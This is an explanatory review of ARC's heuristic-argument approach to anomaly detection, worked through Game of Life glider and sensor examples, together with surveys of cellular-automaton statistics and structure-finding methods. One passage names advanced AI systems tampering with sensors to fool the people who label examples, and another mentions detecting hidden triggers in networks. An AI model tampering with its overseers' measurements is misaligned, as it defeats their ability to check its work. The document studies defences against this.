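A full explanation of the A-B patterns would include more than gliders. ARC gives an example with three causes:

| Cause | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% |
| A and B fire by coincidence | 0.0001% |
| An acorn between A and B sets off both | 0.000001% |

An acorn is a seven-cell pattern that grows for thousands of steps. ARC isn't sure that an acorn could trigger both sensors with the right delay, and uses the acorn as a stand-in for any rare alternative. If the observers accept a pattern whenever any part of this explanation covers it, they will accept coincidences and acorns as gliders.

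Part of the remedy is to explain the correlation instead of the patterns. Coincidences account for about 2.4 per cent of the patterns in the table, but for none of the excess over chance. Without them, gliders account for 99.975 per cent of what remains. The observers can rule out more explanations by adding other regularities they have noticed, for instance that A-B patterns are more common when the surrounding area is quiet. They still can't rule out every alternative, such as a machine built in Life to make the sensors report a glider.

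ARC therefore sets a threshold for how much of the correlation an argument must explain. Suppose gliders explain 99.99 per cent of the correlation in the training data, acorns explain the other 0.01 per cent, and the threshold is 99.9 per cent. ARC's original idea was to take the simplest argument that passes the threshold and hope that it leaves out the acorns. Christiano no longer expects this always to work. The newer idea is to search through all the arguments that pass and label the new pattern "possibly not a glider" if any of them fails to capture it. An argument that covers only gliders passes because it explains 99.99 per cent of the correlation, but it doesn't capture a pattern caused by an acorn, so the detector flags that pattern.

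With a threshold of 99.9 per cent, the search can omit any cause that accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the correlation, whether it is an acorn, an unusual sort of glider or something else rare. The simple argument from earlier would fall well short of the threshold, since it predicts less than half of the A-B patterns. ARC assumes that a much better argument is available.

### Gliders from an unusual source

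Suppose a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, forms by chance and sends a stream of them across A and B. Most people would say that gliders caused these patterns, but the detector would flag them. The argument that explains the training data includes a step in which five cells happen to form a glider in the starting grid, and that step didn't occur here. ARC accepts that a gun is an anomaly, but the observers wanted to detect gliders, and this detector flags anything out of the ordinary.

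Training on examples with guns would solve this, but ARC worries that the observers may not have any such examples. Guns might appear only in worlds that also contain advanced AI systems, which could tamper with the sensors well enough to fool whoever labels the examples.

ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause. The random starting cells are a common cause of both firings, since the glider grew out of them. The glider just before it reaches A is a later common cause, and it is the latest because separate events then make A and B fire. An explanation that starts there doesn't need to mention where the glider came from.

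The detector searches for explanations that each account for the A-B correlation in the training data, A firing in the new example, and B firing in the new example. If any of these explanations fails to capture the correlation in the new example, the detector flags the example.

With a glider gun, ARC hopes that no such explanation exists. To account for the training data, an explanation must include the claim that a glider crossing A with a clear path ahead will produce an A-B pattern. To account for B firing this time, it must also include the fact that a glider crossed A with a clear path. Together, these capture the new pattern, wherever the glider was made. If separate gliders hit the two sensors, an explanation can account for each firing without linking them, so the detector correctly flags that case.

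A correlation normally belongs to a large set of examples, so it is unclear what "the correlation in the new example" means. We could give every step a score by multiplying A's deviation from its average by B's deviation 100 steps later. The average of these scores is the covariance. But whenever both sensors fire, the score is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, whether one glider was responsible or two. For the test, we need a way to divide that number among its causes. ARC thinks cumulant propagation may provide one but doesn't know how far the idea extends. Christiano writes of the proposal as a whole that "we're just not sure if it will work".

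The post goes on to predict how a finished detector would judge several cases. All of these are guesses.

| What happened | ARC's expected verdict |
|---|---|
| One glider crosses A and another crosses B | Not a glider |
| A glider crosses A and hits debris, and the crash creates a new glider heading for B | Not a glider |
| A glider starts to break up on one piece of debris, and a second piece restores it | Probably not, unless this was common in training |
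| A glider gun makes the glider | Hopefully a glider |
| A machine clears the debris out of the glider's way | Hopefully a glider |

The last two verdicts depend on the latest common cause. The machine is the harder case because the usual explanation includes a path that happened to be clear. ARC expects the glider to count if the observers define gliders by the exact delay of 100 steps, since the glider's own motion produces that delay even with help.

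ARC applies the same reasoning to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of getting a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. The correlation to explain is that a certain shape, colour, flavour and set of seeds tend to occur together, and the threshold is 99.9999 per cent. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should count, although, as with the glider gun, this depends on separating the strawberry from the unusual way it arrived. A convincing laboratory imitation shouldn't count, and neither should a copy assembled atom by atom. The copy has all the right physical properties, but they occur together because of the copying machine, whereas in ordinary strawberries they do so because of shared ancestry. Christiano at first thought this verdict was a flaw in the method, but later decided that it was correct. It is in slight tension with the hope that a gun's gliders will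 count, since the copy is also the right object from an unusual source. The two cases differ in which correlation needs explaining. A glider gun has no effect on the delay between the sensors, but the copying machine brings the strawberry's properties together.

### Splitting an argument into special cases

Searching through every argument that passes the threshold creates another problem, and this one affects ordinary gliders too. Take any event X, such as a few particular cells being live at the start. The argument "sometimes a glider travels from A to B" then splits into two:

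- sometimes X happens and a glider travels from A to B;
- sometimes X doesn't happen and a glider travels from A to B.

We can always choose an X that is true of the new example but rare in the training data. We pick any four live cells in the new starting grid, far from the sensors, and let X be that all four are live. In a random grid with 10 per cent of cells live, X is true only 0.01 per cent of the time, so the second half of the split argument still explains about 99.99 per cent of the training correlation and passes the threshold. It doesn't capture the new example, because X is true of it, so the detector would flag every glider it was shown.

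Preferring the simplest argument might rule out such splits, but ARC wasn't pursuing that approach. It hoped the structure of the arguments would rule them out in one of two ways. The reasoning that takes a glider from A to B doesn't involve the four distant cells, so perhaps it should count as capturing the new example whether or not X happened. Alternatively, the detector could start with a single argument and consider only its parts. If that argument doesn't involve the four cells, none of its parts depend on them.

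Christiano calls both options plausible but doesn't work out either. The second seems to depend on how the argument is written, much as independence in rule 30 depended on the choice of prime implicants. If the argument covers all starting positions in one step, the search has nothing to remove. If it goes through thousands of starting positions one at a time, each might account for less than 0.1 per cent of the correlation, and the search could drop whichever one covers the new example.

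### No test on a real automaton so far

The companion post proposes an experiment to test some of this. It uses a Life grid of 100 × 100 cells with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), so a glider takes 200 steps to get from one to the other. An agent can send in gliders from the edge of the grid. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting grid and the agent's gliders, probably with extra training on the full state of the grid. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, a single glider has triggered both. The task is to recognise new cases in which two different gliders happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart.

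No one appears to have published an attempt to run this experiment or the original two-sensor version. LessWrong's *Cellular automata*, a forum index with entries up to July 2025, lists ARC's thought experiment but no post whose title suggests a test of it. At the time of the proposal, ARC was focused on theory, including how to detect hidden triggers in neural networks.

ARC expects a classifier trained to tell the two cases apart to work on a problem this small, while solving the problem through explanations looks much harder. A detector that passed would therefore support ARC's approach only if it got its answers from an explanation of the model's behaviour.

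## How activity in the surrounding cells affects correlations

Activity in the surrounding cells, meaning how many of them are live or changing over a stretch of time, can make ARC's two sensors correlated even if nothing travels between them. Activity varies across a Life grid, and two sensors in a region that is sometimes active will tend to fire during the same periods. Activity can also hide a correlation, because a glider travelling between the sensors usually breaks up if it runs into other live cells.

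Christiano wrote that the observers might notice more A-B patterns when few cells near the sensors were live. In the comments under ARC's post, a reader asked how they could notice this, since they see only the sensors' bits. Christiano replied that the phrase was shorthand, and that the observers would notice a stronger correlation when these sensors and any others they have are quiet. He expects them to make sense of their records by learning which sensors are close together and how active a region is, because activity tends to last and to affect nearby sensors together. They could do this without connecting "active" to live cells.

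### A correlation without gliders

Suppose the region around A and B is active 10 per cent of the time, and that an active or quiet period always outlasts the 100-step delay. Each sensor fires on 0.91 per cent of steps when the region is active and on 0.01 per cent when it is quiet. Within each state, the sensors fire independently. Then:

```
each sensor:  0.1 × 0.91%    + 0.9 × 0.01%     = 0.1%
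A-B pattern:  0.1 × (0.91%)² + 0.9 × (0.01%)²  ≈ 0.00083%
```

If the sensors were independent overall, the second figure would be 0.0001 per cent. Shared activity makes A-B patterns eight times as common, although neither sensor's firing affects the other and no object links them.

Activity in the surrounding cells can also produce the hundredfold excess in ARC's example. If the region is active for a fraction *f* of the time (less than half), shared activity can multiply the rate of joint firing by at most 1/*f*. Suppose *f* is 1 per cent and the sensors fire independently on a tenth of active steps and never on inactive ones. Each sensor would then fire on 0.1 per cent of all steps, and A-B patterns would occur on 0.01 per cent. These match ARC's figures exactly, so the figures alone are not enough to establish that gliders exist.

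The delay is more informative because shared activity would produce about the same excess at 80 or 120 steps as at 100, whereas gliders would produce a narrow peak around 100.

### Comparing quiet and active periods

The observers can also split their records into active and quiet steps, which removes the correlation in the example above. B fires on 0.91 per cent of active steps and 0.01 per cent of quiet steps, whether or not A fired 100 steps earlier.

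Gliders would leave a different trace because they travel best through empty space. Suppose that half of A's firings in quiet periods come from gliders that go on to reach B, and that no glider gets through in active periods:

| | Active periods | Quiet periods | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor fires | 0.91% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| A-B patterns if the sensors were independent | 0.0083% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |
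| A-B patterns from shared activity alone | 0.0083% | 0.000001% | 0.00083% |
| A-B patterns with gliders added | 0.0083% | 0.005% | 0.0053% |

When gliders are present, A-B patterns are 5,000 times as common in quiet periods as they would be if A and B were independent. In active periods they are no more common than expected by chance, so someone who recorded only active periods would find no sign of the gliders.

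The table also shows why Christiano's rewording matters. Even with gliders, A-B patterns occur on a larger share of active steps than of quiet ones, because the sensors fire much more often during active steps. But the correlation is stronger in quiet periods.

This comparison assumes that the observers know when the region is active. If they have to judge from the sensors, they will make mistakes, which can produce correlations that look like evidence of gliders. If they call a period quiet when neither sensor fires in 100 steps, excluding the two readings they want to explain, they would misclassify about 16 per cent of active periods as quiet. Even without gliders, A-B patterns would then be about 22 times as common in the "quiet" periods as independence predicts, compared with eight times overall. Nearly all of the patterns in the "quiet" periods would come from the few misclassified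 active ones.

A safer measure is how often B fires 100 steps after A does. Without gliders, this happens after 0.83 per cent of A's firings overall and 0.57 per cent of those in periods classified as quiet. With gliders, the figure for periods classified as quiet would be about 19 per cent, even with the same classification errors.

Another difficulty is that activity and gliders cause each other. Bagnoli's review *Cellular Automata* (1998) describes how a typical run of Life breaks up after some hundreds of steps into colonies of activity separated by nearly empty patches. A glider sometimes restarts activity in one of these quiet patches. If a glider crosses both sensors and then sets off a burst of activity near B, an observer who measures activity afterwards will classify the case as "active" and may discard a real glider. Measuring activity before A fires avoids this mistake.

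Activity in the surrounding cells produces gliders as well as blocking them. The R-pentomino, for example, releases six gliders before it settles, whereas a grid that had always been empty would have none. We should expect the clearest correlation when activity elsewhere produces gliders and the path between the sensors is quiet. Looking only at the quietest periods could miss this correlation.

Random runs can also fail to reveal that a rule supports gliders. *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata* (Cohen, 2026) searched all 262,144 rules that, like Life, depend only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. It tested every starting pattern that fits in a three-by-three square for gliders that repeat within 16 steps. Some rules that have such gliders rarely or never produced one from random starts. Observers who correctly reported no glider-like correlation in their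 records of one of these rules would therefore be wrong to conclude that the rule doesn't allow gliders.

### One active zone or two

Christiano also distinguishes a single active zone containing both sensors from two separate pockets of activity, one around each sensor. The two cases are easy to tell apart over many runs. If each pocket is active 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the sensors are also independent and A-B patterns fall back to 0.0001 per cent of steps.

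Two sensors can't distinguish these cases on a single occasion, because both fire often in either one. Adding sensors between A and B would help, since a single zone should set them off too. Christiano proposes treating activity the way ARC hopes to treat gliders. Observers would look for a heuristic argument that explains why nearby sensors tend to be active together, then check whether it captures the new case. As with gliders, how to define "captures" is still unsolved.

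Cornu and Hilhorst measured how strongly the states of two cells in Life depend on each other at the same moment, at different distances. From starts with 30 per cent of cells live, the typical range of this dependence (the correlation length) grew with time and levelled off at about 50 cells after several thousand steps. Their formula gives about 12 cells at step 1,000, where ARC's imagined runs end. ARC's sensors are about 35 cells apart in a straight line, so at that step they would be roughly three correlation lengths apart.

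The dependence can also be negative. At step 50, two cells about 27 apart were slightly less likely to both be live than if they were independent. These measurements average over all directions and compare cells only at the same step, so they can't separate the effect of gliders from that of shared activity.

Some evidence supports the example's assumption that activity outlasts the delay. Late in a run, the excess of live cells over the final level shrinks with a characteristic time of about 1,800 steps, so it falls by only about 5 per cent in 100 steps. That rate is for the whole grid, though, and a small region may change much faster.

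### What independence predicts for Life, and what happens

An argument that treats all cells as independent and gives them one shared density has no room for busy and quiet regions. ARC's simplest estimate is of this kind. Its formula can be shortened to

```
p' = 28 p³ (1 − p)⁵ (3 − p)
```

*Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state* (Reia and Kinouchi, 2014) lists the three densities that this formula leaves unchanged: 0, about 19 per cent and about 37 per cent. The middle one is unstable, so a grid that starts slightly below it dies out and one that starts slightly above it settles at 37 per cent. A grid that starts above about 56 per cent also dies out, because overcrowding kills so many cells in the first step that the density falls below 19 per cent.

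Simulations look nothing like this. Cornu and Hilhorst obtained their figure of 2.87 per cent from only one starting density, but they cite simulations by other groups in which starts from about 15 to 75 per cent all led to the same final density:

| Live cells at the start | Long-run density if cells were independent | Long-run density in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19% | 0 | about 2.9% |
| 19–56% | 37% | about 2.9% |
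| 56–75% | 0 | about 2.9% |

Reia and Kinouchi checked where the error comes from by changing who neighbours whom. They ran Life's rule on 10,000 cells but gave each cell eight neighbours chosen at random from the whole grid. The density then followed the formula and settled at 37 per cent. The rule was the same in both cases, so the gap must come from the fact that real neighbours are close together and share neighbours of their own. (Shuffling the cells of an image, a control used in tests of attribution maps, removes spatial arrangement in a similar way.)

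The proposed explanation is that empty bubbles form by chance in the active grid and slowly spread. At the edge of a bubble, a cell's neighbourhood is on average half empty and half at 37 per cent density, so its overall density is about 18.5 per cent, just below the 19 per cent needed to survive. Under the formula, this density falls to about 17.9 per cent in one step, so the share of dead cells at the edge grows by a factor of only about 1.006. This slow spread helps explain why Life stays active for so long.

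To test this picture, Reia and Kinouchi described the grid as a mixture of active regions, empty regions and the borders between them. They fitted the shares of each to how many live neighbours cells had:

| | Step 10 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Active, at 37% density | 34% | 1% |
| Border, at about 18.5% density | 39% | 17% |
| Empty | 27% | 82% |

The shares at step 2,000 imply a density of about 3.5 per cent, which is close to the simulated value. I find the picture convincing for the early part of a run but less so for the late part, because it explains why the active regions shrink but not why the density stops at 2.9 per cent instead of falling to zero. A mixture with adjustable shares can also fit a grid that contains no real borders.

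Stable debris accounts for the remainder. By the end of a run, almost all the live cells belong to about a dozen kinds of small object, two to five cells across, which either stay fixed or oscillate. The simplest is the block, a two-by-two square in which each cell has three live neighbours and so survives indefinitely. If the same 2.87 per cent of cells were live but scattered at random, only about 0.17 per cent would be live at the next step, whereas the proportion stays at 2.87 per cent when the live cells are grouped into debris.

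The rule itself doesn't force the density to be low either. Reia and Kinouchi note that a grid packed with blocks separated by single lines of dead cells stays at 44 per cent density. Density alone therefore doesn't determine what a Life grid will do next, so any estimate that tracks only density will be wrong for some grids.

The assumption that cells are independent works better for many other rules. Reia and Kinouchi compared its predictions with simulations for 3,501 rules related to Life that should settle at a steady, non-zero density. The predictions were close for many of these rules because one kind of region filled the whole grid. They overestimated density most for rules under which empty regions coexisted with active ones or filled the grid.

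### Tracking blocks of cells

Bagnoli's review describes two ways to improve the estimate, one of which is to follow the rule exactly for several steps and assume independence only at the start of each stretch. *Some facts of life* (Bagnoli, Rechtman and Ruffo, 1991) develops approximations for Life's density. Reia and Kinouchi describe one of these as covering two steps at a time and judge it insufficient because it still assumes one uniform density.

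The calculation is much harder for three steps because Life's three-step table is so large. Beer (2017), in *Computing Aggregate Properties of Preimages for 2D Cellular Automata*, made it feasible by building up the totals one row at a time, without visiting every table entry.

The standard correction for correlated neighbours is local structure theory, which Gutowitz, Victor and Knight (1987), in *Local structure theory for cellular automata*, introduced for one-dimensional automata. It tracks the probability of every block of *k* neighbouring cells instead of the density alone. Each update has three stages:

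1. Estimate the probabilities of longer blocks from those of the *k*-cell blocks. An elementary automaton needs blocks of *k* + 2 cells, because the new states at the two ends depend on one more cell on each side.
2. Apply the rule to each longer block to find the *k*-cell block it produces.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the longer blocks that produce the same result.

Only the first stage is approximate. With pairs of cells, the estimate for three cells *a b c* is

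```
P(abc) ≈ P(ab) × P(bc) / P(b)
```

This estimate assumes that once we know *b*, learning *a* tells us nothing more about *c*. Fukś (2013), in *Construction of local structure maps for cellular automata*, shows that such an estimate adds no structure beyond what the known blocks require. He also shows that for two-state automata, 2^(*k*−1) numbers are enough to fix the probabilities of all blocks of up to *k* cells, so pairs need two numbers and ten-cell blocks need 512.

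The regular background of rule 18, in which every other cell is dead and the rest can be anything, shows what pairs can and can't represent. Let fair coin flips decide the cells in between. The chance of finding each pattern at a randomly chosen place is then:

| Pattern | True probability | Independent cells | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 6.3% | 0 |
| 101 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 1001 | 0 | 3.5% | 5.6% |

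Estimates based on pairs of cells correctly exclude 11 and are better for 101 than estimates that assume independence, but they are worse for 1001. The pattern 1001 can't occur because one of its live cells would have to be in a place where cells are always dead. Blocks of four would exclude it but still allow 100001, which is impossible for the same reason. Blocks of any length will still allow some longer impossible pattern.

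Fukś proves that the approximation approaches the exact probabilities at any given step as the blocks get longer. The proof doesn't establish how long the blocks must be, or guarantee that short ones give a good estimate of the long-run state. Gutowitz and colleagues reported that the approximation gave exact results in simple cases and, in simulations, appeared to describe the statistics of more complex ones accurately. More than 30 years later, *Evaluating the Quality of Local Structure Approximation Using Elementary Rule 14* (2020) noted that there were still few rigorous results. It tests the approximation on rule 14 because some of the rule's block probabilities are known exactly.

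A newer result shows that the choice of what to estimate can matter as much as block length. *Approximating dynamics of a number-conserving cellular automaton by a finite-dimensional dynamical system* (2026) examines a rule that keeps the number of live cells and the number of 101 blocks constant. A calculation based on three-cell blocks predicts the exact long-run probabilities of blocks of up to three cells, but only if it also uses the fact that the probability of 00100 is constant. Replacing that constant with the usual estimate makes the predictions wrong. ARC's heuristic arguments need to be supplemented with specific facts in the same way.

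*Local Structure Theory in More Than One Dimension* (Gutowitz and Victor, 1987) extended the method to grids, studied Life in detail, and found that small blocks approximated some of its statistical properties well. Density seems to have been harder to approximate, as Reia and Kinouchi cite this work among earlier attempts that failed to reproduce the simulated value. Part of the difficulty is that even small objects need blocks with many possible patterns. A two-by-two piece of debris with its border of dead cells fills a four-by-four square, which has 65,536 possible patterns. A glider with its border fills a five-by-five square, which has 33.5 million.

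Larger blocks still wouldn't explain ARC's correlation directly. The smallest square that contains both sensors has 676 cells, which is far too many to list every pattern in a table. Block probabilities also describe the grid at one moment, while the A-B correlation spans 100 steps. Tracking blocks could correct the densities that ARC's simple argument gets wrong, but the argument would still have to include the glider as a separate step.

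## Finding structure from observed runs alone

ARC's argument works only if someone already knows about the glider and adds it. Other researchers have developed methods that search recorded runs for moving structures. Users of these methods record the state of every cell at every step, so they have far more data than ARC's observers. With such a record, the rule is usually easy to recover by listing each neighbourhood that occurs and the state that follows it, but the larger patterns are harder to find.

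### Backgrounds and particles

Crutchfield and Young introduced computational mechanics in 1989, and Hanson and Crutchfield applied it to automata in the 1990s, dividing a run into domains and particles. A domain is a regular background that the rule preserves. A particle is a localised break in the background that lasts from step to step and may move. Gliders are particles that repeat as they move.

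Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, describe the procedure:

1. Propose a background and write it as a finite-state machine, a small diagram of states and arrows that generates every row the pattern allows and no others. The background of rule 18, in which every other cell is dead and the rest are free, needs two states. One always produces a 0, and the other produces a 0 or a 1.
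2. Apply the rule to the whole set of rows at once, by combining this machine with one that represents the rule.
3. Simplify the result and compare it with the original. If the same machine comes back, immediately or after a fixed number of steps, the rule preserves the background.
4. Build a filter that reads along each row of a real run and marks the cells that don't fit. Marked cells that stay together from row to row form a particle.

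No formula supplies the candidates, but a computer can list small machines in order of size and test each one. The test is exact.

In rule 18's background, live cells occupy only every second place, so the number of zeros between one live cell and the next is always odd. An even number means that two stretches of background meet out of step, and this is the rule's only kind of particle. In the run below, the last column gives the length of the even gap:

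```
step 0    0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0     2
step 1    0 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0     0
step 2    1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1     8
step 3    0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0     6
step 4    1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0     4
step 5    0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0     2
step 6    1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0     0
```

The particle moves three places to the right between steps 1 and 6. Its path depends on the free cells around it, so it moves randomly when the starting state is random. When two particles meet, both disappear because the second shift cancels the first.

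Rule 54 has a more orderly background, which alternates between rows of repeated 0001 and rows of repeated 1110. The rule supports four kinds of particle. One stays in place, one moves left, one moves right, and the fourth forms when a left-moving and a right-moving particle collide.

### Grouping pasts by what follows them

The procedure above needs the rule, and observers can't always recover it. If they see an elementary automaton only through a second three-cell lookup table, their record may not fit any local rule, however large its neighbourhood. Other methods avoid this problem by using only the record.

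These methods use a cell's past light cone, which consists of the cell itself and all the earlier cells that could have influenced it. The future light cone contains the later cells that it could influence. The steps are:

1. For each cell in the run, record both light cones to a fixed depth.
2. For each distinct past, collect the futures that followed it.
3. Group together the pasts that lead to the same futures with the same probabilities. Each group is a local causal state.
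4. Replace the cell's 0 or 1 with a label for its group.

In 2006 Shalizi and colleagues turned these groups into a score, local statistical complexity. Pita describes it as the amount of information from a cell's past light cone needed to predict its future. If a group contains a fraction *p* of all cells, each cell in it scores log₂(1/*p*) bits. A cell scores 1 bit if its group covers half the run, and about 10 bits if its group covers a thousandth. Backgrounds score low because they consist of a few common groups, while particles and collisions score higher.

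However, different kinds of particle can have the same score. Rupe and Crutchfield object that the score only helps people recognise structures by eye, and they keep the labels instead. They define a domain as a region where the labels repeat regularly in space and time, even if the cells don't. They define a particle as a localised, lasting departure from that pattern.

| Rule | Labels in the background | Labels repeat every | Do the cells repeat too? | Depth of past used |
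|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 2 cells, 2 steps | No | 8 steps |
| 22 | 8 | 4 cells, 4 steps | No | 10 steps |
| 54 | 8 | 4 cells, 4 steps | Yes | 3 steps |
| 110 | 14 | 14 cells, 7 steps | Yes | 3 steps |

For rule 18, one label marks the cells that must be dead and the other marks the free cells, and together they form a checkerboard. For rule 54, some of the labels inside the particle that forms in a collision are those of the two particles that collided, in the same arrangement. The new particle therefore appears to be a bound pair, which isn't obvious from the raw cells.

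Irregular backgrounds require deeper past light cones, which take more data to analyze. The earliest row of a past light cone determines the rest, so the number of possible pasts grows with depth as fast as the lookup table for applying the rule over that many steps, and a run has to contain each common past many times. The definition also covers two-dimensional grids such as the Game of Life's, but the number of possible pasts grows much faster there.

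The results were less clear for rule 18's particles than for its background. When Rupe and Crutchfield removed the background labels, more than the particles remained, so they had to pick out the labels that were localised and lasting. They left the reason for the extra labels to future work. The light-cone method and a filter that reads each row separately also disagree about how large a particle is. In the run above, the even gap grows from zero cells to eight between steps 1 and 2, faster than any influence can travel. The filter treats the whole gap as the particle, but light cones can't represent such a jump. The two methods agree closely only when the particle's growth is limited to the speed at which influence travels.

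### Storage, transfer and modification

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya ask where the information about a cell's next state comes from. Storage is the part that the cell's own past supplies, and transfer is the part that a neighbour adds. Modification occurs when sources together give information that none of them gives alone, as when particles collide.

They measure transfer with transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in 2000. Let *x'* be the next state of the receiving cell X, and let *y* be the current state of a neighbour Y. The local transfer at one cell and one step is

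```
                     p( x' | last k states of X, y )
t(Y → X)  =  log2   ---------------------------------
                     p( x' | last k states of X )
```

Transfer entropy is the average of this quantity over the run. The local value is positive when knowing *y* raises the probability of the actual outcome and negative when it lowers it. Conditioning on X's last *k* states leaves out whatever those states already predict. This version is called apparent transfer entropy. The complete version also conditions on X's other neighbour, in both the numerator and the denominator.

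In an elementary automaton, the information in a cell's next state is the sum of the cell's information storage, the apparent transfer from one neighbour, and the complete transfer from the other.

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, tested the measure on rule 110. They ran 10,000 cells from random starts, discarded the first 30 steps and analysed the next 600. With *k* = 1, the map of transfer showed the gliders no more clearly than the raw run did. The gliders stood out from *k* = 6 upwards, because the background repeats every seven steps and a cell's last six states are enough to predict its next one unless something disturbs the cell.

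At one point on a glider moving right, the actual next state had a probability of 0.038 given the cell's past and its right neighbour. Adding the left neighbour raised this to 1, a transfer of log₂(1/0.038), or 4.7 bits. Elsewhere in the run, cells with the same past and right neighbour continued the background, which had a probability of 0.96. There the left neighbour added only about 0.06 bits, by showing that no glider was arriving.

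At the glider, the right neighbour alone was misleading because it lowered the probability of what actually happened from 0.16 to 0.038, a transfer of about −2 bits.

With *k* = 16, the map showed mainly the leading edges of the gliders. Gliders that stay in place disappeared from it because their own past predicts them. A transfer map can therefore miss some of an automaton's particles. The average over the whole run gives no sign that gliders exist.

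Lizier and colleagues conclude that gliders are the dominant carriers of transferred information, though not the only ones, and they found the same for rule 54. For rule 18, the main carriers were the wandering particles, which appeared on the map as lines one cell wide. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) adds that a repeating background with no gliders anywhere stores information but transfers none.

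### What counts as a correct answer

A rule table doesn't list gliders or backgrounds, so it can't be used to check whether these methods are right. Researchers usually compare the results with structures that people had already identified. Lizier and colleagues, for example, rejected *k* = 1 because the known gliders didn't show up. Their argument from the seven-step background independently supports *k* = 6. Comparing results with known gliders can't confirm a structure that nobody had noticed before.

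The backgrounds that the finite-state method finds give Rupe and Crutchfield a firmer benchmark, because it can be proved that a rule preserves them. *A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2017) reports strong empirical evidence that local causal states identify exactly the same backgrounds. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018) conjecture this but don't prove it in *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata*.

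One weakness of the evidence is that Rupe and Crutchfield compared the methods on runs that started from a row already belonging to a known background, and then checked that the labels repeated. This is easier than finding an unknown background in a random run. For rules 18 and 54, they also compared the two methods on runs from random starts, and the results agreed well. For rule 110, they filtered a random run with only local causal states, and for rule 22, they showed only a run that started inside the background.

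Proving that a rule preserves a background doesn't show that the background matters in practice. Rule 18's background contains only five of the eight possible neighbourhoods, because two live cells are never adjacent. Eight rules, including rule 90, match rule 18 on those five neighbourhoods and so preserve the background, whatever they output for the other three. In five of these rules (26, 82, 154, 210 and 218), the background doesn't seem to be a dominant behaviour in runs from random starts.

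A failure to find structure is also hard to interpret. Lizier and colleagues found plenty of information transfer in rule 22 but no coherent structure, in line with earlier filtering work. Yet in an unpublished 2002 report, Crutchfield and McTague had already found a background for this rule by searching through a list of finite-state machines. This background alternates between two patterns, and on it rule 22 gives the same result as rule 90 at every other step.

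Nobody has identified a regular background for rule 30, and Pita notes that its particles can't be defined without one. Rule 22 is a reason not to treat this as proof that no such background exists. Rupe and Crutchfield point out that every known irregular background of an elementary rule comes from a link with rule 90, and they ask whether this is because researchers have concentrated on that rule. A wider rule, which reads five cells, has an irregular background that they did not find to be linked to any XOR-type rule like rule 90. Pita's analysis of the rule table makes a background like rule 18's unlikely for rule 30, but a more complicated one remains possible.

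### Prediction and causal influence

The main objection to all these measures is that predictive information is not causal influence. A neighbour may help us predict a cell without affecting it, or affect it without improving our prediction. Two of the researchers behind local transfer entropy developed this point themselves. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the measure with information flow, which Ay and Polani had defined in terms of interventions:

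```
                               p( x' | set y, set s )
f(Y → X)  =  log2   ---------------------------------------------
                     sum over y* of  p( y* | set s ) p( x' | set y*, set s )
```

Here *s* is the current states of X and its other neighbour, *y\** runs over the possible states of Y, and "set" means that an experimenter imposes the value. In a deterministic automaton the numerator is 1. If a flip test would show that changing *y* makes no difference to *x'*, the denominator is also 1 and the flow is zero. If it would show a difference, the denominator is the probability that Y has its actual value, so the flow is 1 bit when Y's two states are equally likely.

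In rule 54, flipping the left neighbour changes the outcome only when the right neighbour is dead. With fair coin flips the average flow would therefore be 0.5 bits. In actual runs Lizier and Prokopenko measured 0.523 bits, compared with 0.080 bits of apparent transfer entropy and 0.193 of complete transfer entropy. Their maps show where the measures differ:

| Part of the run | Transfer entropy | Information flow |
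|---|---|---|
| Background | Almost none | High, in a repeating pattern |
| Glider | High in the direction of motion | About as high as in the background |

Cells in the background are predictable from their own past, so their neighbours add almost no information. But changing a neighbour would still change them. Their states repeat in cycles of up to four steps, and a two-state cell that depended only on its own current state couldn't produce a cycle longer than two. Gliders follow the same rule, so one cell's influence on the next is no stronger in a glider than in the background.

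The finding that gliders are the main carriers of information is therefore about prediction. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first using interventions, wherever possible, to establish which cells influence which, and then using transfer entropy to study what those cells transmit. Without interventions, observers can sometimes estimate information flow from records, but only if the records include every relevant combination of states. Local causal states have the same limitation as transfer entropy, since Rupe and Crutchfield write that, despite their name, these states don't detect direct causal relationships.

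Like the flip test, information flow misses back-up causes. In rule 54's neighbourhood 101, either live neighbour alone is enough to give 1, so the flow from each is zero.

Information flow also can't separate gliders from the background, because it covers only a single step. Following an intervention for more steps may separate them. In *Toy Models of Top Down Causation*, Kent (2019) flipped single cells in runs of rule 110. Disturbances that started far from a glider usually died out without reaching it, but those that started close to one could permanently change the number and type of gliders. Kent also flipped each of 21 cells between two gliders that were about to collide, one cell per run, and 15 of the flips changed which gliders eventually emerged. Kent was illustrating ideas about consciousness and didn't test a detection method, but the examples suggest that lasting effects could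 distinguish gliders where immediate effects don't.

### Inputs that act together

Transfer entropy has a different problem when two neighbours jointly determine a cell. At the free cells of rule 18's background, the next state is the XOR of the two neighbours, as in rule 90. Lizier and colleagues found no apparent transfer from either neighbour there, but about 1 bit of complete transfer from each.

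The next state contains only 1 bit, so the two complete transfers of 1 bit each can't both be shares of it. The sum given earlier avoids double counting by adding the apparent transfer from one neighbour to the complete transfer from the other, which gives 0 + 1. But this assigns the whole bit to whichever neighbour comes second, and the order is arbitrary. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, would give each neighbour half a bit.

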